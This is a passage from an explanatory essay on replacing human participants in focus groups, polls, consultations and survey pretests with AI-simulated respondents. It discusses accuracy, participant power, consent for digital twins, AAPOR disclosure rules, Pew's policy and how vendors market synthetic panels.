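Real focus groups have faults too. A forceful participant can silence the others, and people with free time are more likely to attend. Party factions sometimes leak only the findings that suit them. Simulation could make this selective leaking worse, because a faction can cheaply rerun a session until it gets the result it wants.

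### If the simulation were perfectly accurate

If a simulation always produced the discussion that real voters would have had, the objections about agreeableness and repetition would no longer apply, and neither would most of the argument against using it to study how opinions form.

But the simulation would also be more useful for manipulation. Novelli and colleagues want to ban three uses however well they work: designing attacks by simulating another party's voters, discouraging particular groups from voting, and refining disinformation.

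They also worry that party staff will lose the ability to interpret real conversations, for example to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm. They concede that a party that could never afford focus groups may gain more than it loses. A perfect simulation would make it less necessary for staff to have this ability, but after a scandal or a change of leader the party would have to ask real voters to check that the simulation was still accurate, and it would need staff who could understand the answers.

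*Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for campaign professionals, argues that even if a simulated answer is right, no voter gave it. This objection matters little to a party that only wants to predict which slogan will work, but much more to one that claims to have listened to voters.

### Pilots, harmful studies and missing people

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can already use simulations for pilot studies, which check a planned study for faults, and exploratory studies, which look for ideas worth testing. A false lead usually does little harm in either, because the researchers will test it on people later. *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives* (Nautilus) cites exploratory research that cost $2,125 with simulated participants and would have cost an estimated $375,000 with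 people. Such savings matter most to students and to researchers in poor countries.

Anthis and colleagues also suggest simulating many variations of a study's design to find which are worth repeating with people. In the longer term, they hope to simulate studies that nobody could run, such as a test of a major national policy. Researchers could then check only parts of the simulation against human data. Anthis and colleagues say this goal depends on progress with several problems, including uniform answers and poor performance in new situations.

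Simulation can also spare participants harm. Agnew and colleagues, who oppose replacing people, acknowledge that inaccuracy alone doesn't defeat this argument, because a researcher may accept worse data to avoid hurting anyone. Simulation can reduce the number of dangerous ideas that reach a human study, but skipping that study moves the risk to the public. If researchers test advice for suicidal people only on a model, for example, the first people at risk from bad advice will be those who need help.

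The argument also assumes that simulated participants cannot be harmed. Anthis and colleagues ask whether humanlike AI systems might one day deserve moral standing, in which case studies on them would need ethics review too.

Some also hope that simulation can represent people who don't answer surveys, since researchers can't ethically force anyone to take part. Harvard's Ash Center adds that researchers can use a model to simulate groups too small to survey reliably, and can get immediate answers to follow-up questions. But models often misrepresent such groups, and simulations of them are the hardest to check.

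### What a participant can do

Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles, which better models may overcome, from conflicts that would remain even if the model were perfect. The main conflict concerns power. They draw on Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that real participation must give power to people who are excluded from political and economic decisions. A human participant can refuse a question, withdraw her data, complain to a regulator or join others in opposing a project.

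Replacing participants with a model gives the researcher control over decisions that participants used to share. A model can generate an objection, and the right prompt may produce one that the researcher had not considered. But that objection is not a refusal by the person being simulated, and the researcher can delete it and run the program again.

The other conflict concerns understanding. When a person chooses one of two website designs, a researcher interprets the choice partly by imagining herself in that person's place. Agnew and colleagues contrast this with an alien pressing the same button. The researcher would have a data point, but no good reason to think anything like a human preference caused it. They believe that language models, despite their human training data, give researchers only a very limited basis for imagining themselves in the model's place.

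Molly Crockett and Lisa Messeri also criticize replacing participants. Agnew and colleagues cite their point that models' training data reinforce psychology's focus on Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Bickley describes Crockett and Messeri's broader warning about "illusions of understanding", in which people overestimate what they have learned from AI output that looks insightful. An accurate forecast can create this illusion, because someone who can predict that a message will work may still not know why.

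Anthis and colleagues reply to critics that theory alone can't settle the debate and that rigorous tests are needed. Tests can show whether a simulation represents older or religious people accurately, but not whether those people should have a say. Anthis and colleagues mainly ask whether good simulations are possible, and only briefly discuss whether anyone should build them.

However, much research with real people would also fail Arnstein's standard. Someone who ticks boxes in a survey about soft drinks has almost no influence on the company. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticize projects that call people participants without giving them any power. How much influence people lose when a simulation replaces them therefore depends on how much they would otherwise have had.

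### Pretesting a questionnaire

The case for simulation is strongest when a polling firm tests a questionnaire before using it, because the savings are real and people will still answer the final version. Simulated respondents can find technical faults, such as a rule that sends people without a car to a question about parking. According to notes on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for a professional association, lists testing before a survey as one of three applications of AI as a respondent, along with filling in missing answers and creating synthetic data.

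Luke Hewitt, who helped run the tests on 70 survey experiments, says in Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025) that trust in the model matters less when researchers use it only to help choose conditions or wording. For a survey about abuse or suicide, researchers could also use a simulated pretest to find and remove some badly worded questions before they upset anyone.

The argument about power is weaker here but still applies. A real person in a pretest can explain that none of the answers fits her because she supports the charge only if the last bus runs later. Simulated respondents also show too much knowledge and rarely choose "not sure", so they may easily answer a question that would confuse many people. The firm could use them to remove obvious faults and then show the questionnaire to a small, varied group of people.

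### Publishing a poll

A published poll is a claim about what people told a pollster. If a firm publishes simulated answers as a poll to save money, that claim is false, even if the percentages are right. The firm could honestly publish the simulated answers as a forecast, with evidence of how accurate similar forecasts have been.

Poll respondents can together contradict what politicians expect, even though each one has little influence on the result. The political scientist James Bisbee, who tested ChatGPT on feelings toward social groups, told Mother Jones in 2026 that politicians rely on polls to understand the public mood and adjust their policies. In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries about leaders who learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. If that changed people's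 opinions, the AI's forecast could become partly self-fulfilling.

Most polls carry little risk for participants, so protecting them from harm is rarely a reason to simulate a poll. An exception is polling in a country where people risk punishment for criticizing the government. A simulation might give outsiders some idea of opinion there, but the government could also publish a more flattering simulation and claim to have consulted the public.

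Estimating the views of people who don't answer polls is a better reason to use simulated respondents, but only if the firm can show, by comparison with a more thorough survey, that the simulated answers make the estimate more accurate. Even a simulation that has worked well needs regular checks of this kind, so simulation could reduce the number of real interviews but not eliminate them.

### Consulting people about a decision

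Suppose a city wants to consult residents before it introduces a congestion charge. A simulation might correctly predict that 52 percent support the charge and that most opponents worry about the cost. But the consultation is also supposed to let residents influence the plan. A home care worker might ask for an exemption because she crosses the boundary six times a day. If the city ignores her, she can bring colleagues to the next meeting and ask why.

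A simulation can't give residents influence over the city's decision, however cheap or accurate it is. Avoiding harm to residents is an equally weak reason to replace them with a simulation, because the charge may affect them whether or not the city consults them.

Simulation could still help the city prepare by suggesting likely objections or showing that a planned evening meeting would miss people who work at night. The city could then visit those people at work or pay them to attend. If it used simulated night workers instead, it wouldn't find out whether its guesses were right, and the real workers would still have no say.

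Some residents may not want to spend their evenings at meetings. Agnew and colleagues accept that people might wish to give up their role, but argue that a fair process would involve asking them first. They also suggest letting participants help set the agenda and monitor how their substitutes represent them. A resident who chose a digital twin to speak for her, and could read its statements and withdraw it, would keep some of the control she has over a human representative.

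### Consent to being simulated

A real person's twin can answer questions that the person never agreed to answer. Suppose the nurse from Ohio gives a polling firm a two-hour interview for a study on transport. A year later, the firm asks her twin about abortion, or lets a political party test attack ads on the twin. She could have skipped the abortion question in a survey, and her consent to the interview does not clearly cover either use.

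Consent becomes more important as simulations become more accurate, because an accurate simulation of a nurse can reveal an opinion she wanted to keep private. When the simulation is wrong, it attributes to her an opinion she doesn't hold.

More detailed simulations generally need more personal data. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding a participant's emails, messages and social media posts, and possibly text written by friends, family or coworkers. A participant who shares her messages can't consent on behalf of the people who wrote to her. Novelli and colleagues stress that data for political simulations may reveal people's political opinions, which calls for explicit consent where the law requires it, collecting as little data as possible, and removing or disguising names. They therefore don't treat the most detailed simulation as best for every purpose.

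A consent form at the start of a study would give the nurse little control over later uses. The firm could let her choose which topics and clients it may use her twin for, see the twin's answers, and set a date on which it must delete her data. Deletion is fairly simple if the firm puts her interview in a prompt, but much harder if it has fine-tuned a model on many people's answers, because the model's parameters don't store hers separately.

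On consent, Novelli and colleagues also say that real people should know in advance if their group includes simulated participants or an AI moderator, even if knowing changes how they talk. They would consider waiting until afterward to tell them only in exceptional cases, with independent review, an immediate explanation, and a chance to stop further use of the data.

### Rules on labels and disclosure

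Professional rules on simulated opinion have so far focused on disclosure. Under the June 2026 code of ethics of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), simulated respondents are not research participants, and researchers who include them in a supposed study of public opinion must identify them as AI-generated. The code also states that words like "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come primarily from people. AAPOR's March draft, *Proposed Code for member review* (2026), proposed not using these words for data created through AI.

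AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) also lists requirements for researchers to explain how they created an artificial sample and to report how many human responses an estimate is based on. Without the second requirement, a firm that surveyed 300 people and simulated 9,700 more could claim a sample of 10,000. Readers might then assume a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, although a random sample of 300 people has one of nearly 6. In its *Call for Comments*, AAPOR also proposed that researchers disclose what they used AI for and how people supervised it.

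Labels help only if people who share the results keep them. In August 2026, according to AAPOR, an organization admitted that it had published fake polls as a "social experiment". At least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had already shared them. The results were made up, and AAPOR did not attribute them to an AI simulation, but a simulated poll could spread the same way. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne announced in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it would leave out simulated polls.

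The Pew Research Center goes further than disclosure by ruling out simulated respondents. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) says that real people answer Pew's surveys and that the center doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. The policy doesn't give a level of accuracy at which Pew would begin to do so. It was published two days before the test in which Pew's synthetic poll missed by 12 points on average. Pew does use AI for other tasks, such as sorting people's written answers into categories, and promises to describe any meaningful use in a report's methodology. People choose the research topics and decide what to ask.

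### How firms defend synthetic panels

Companies that sell simulated respondents mostly advertise speed, cost and detail. Agnew and colleagues report that one firm, Synthetic Users, uses the slogan "simulate to accelerate". *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* mentions a company that offers user research "without the users", though the paper argues that models can complement participants but not replace them. Mother Jones reports that a co-founder of Synthetic Users called its data "infinitely richer" than the "bland" feedback companies usually get. Richer answers are not necessarily more accurate, since real customers may have bland opinions.

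Larger companies and investors have joined the market. FiftyPlusOne reports that the survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine simulated and human panels on one platform. Three of the researchers behind the interview-based twins founded Simile, which raised $100 million in February 2026.

Some sellers make more modest claims. The polling company Ipsos built personas of voters for Britain's 2024 election. Its *Marginal Moments* acknowledges that the personas can't fully replicate human decisions and says they are probably most useful for early creative work. *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?*, an article in Research Live, notes that three of five such personas chose the winning candidate in their constituency. It takes this as a sign that the personas mirrored real voting, but five are far too few to test that. The Times of London, which uses AI to simulate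 focus groups modelled on human audiences, prefers the term "synthetic research" to "synthetic audiences", according to Digiday's *How The Times is using AI to model synthetic focus groups*.

The research consultancy Naxion offers a more serious defense in *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*. It argues that most independent tests use simulations that researchers built themselves from general-purpose models, and that these may do worse than commercial products. But it admits that the best commercial products are not necessarily much better, and that vendors rarely offer them for independent testing. Before buying such a product, a company can give the vendor the questions from a recent survey of its own customers, withhold the unpublished results, and compare them with the simulated ones.
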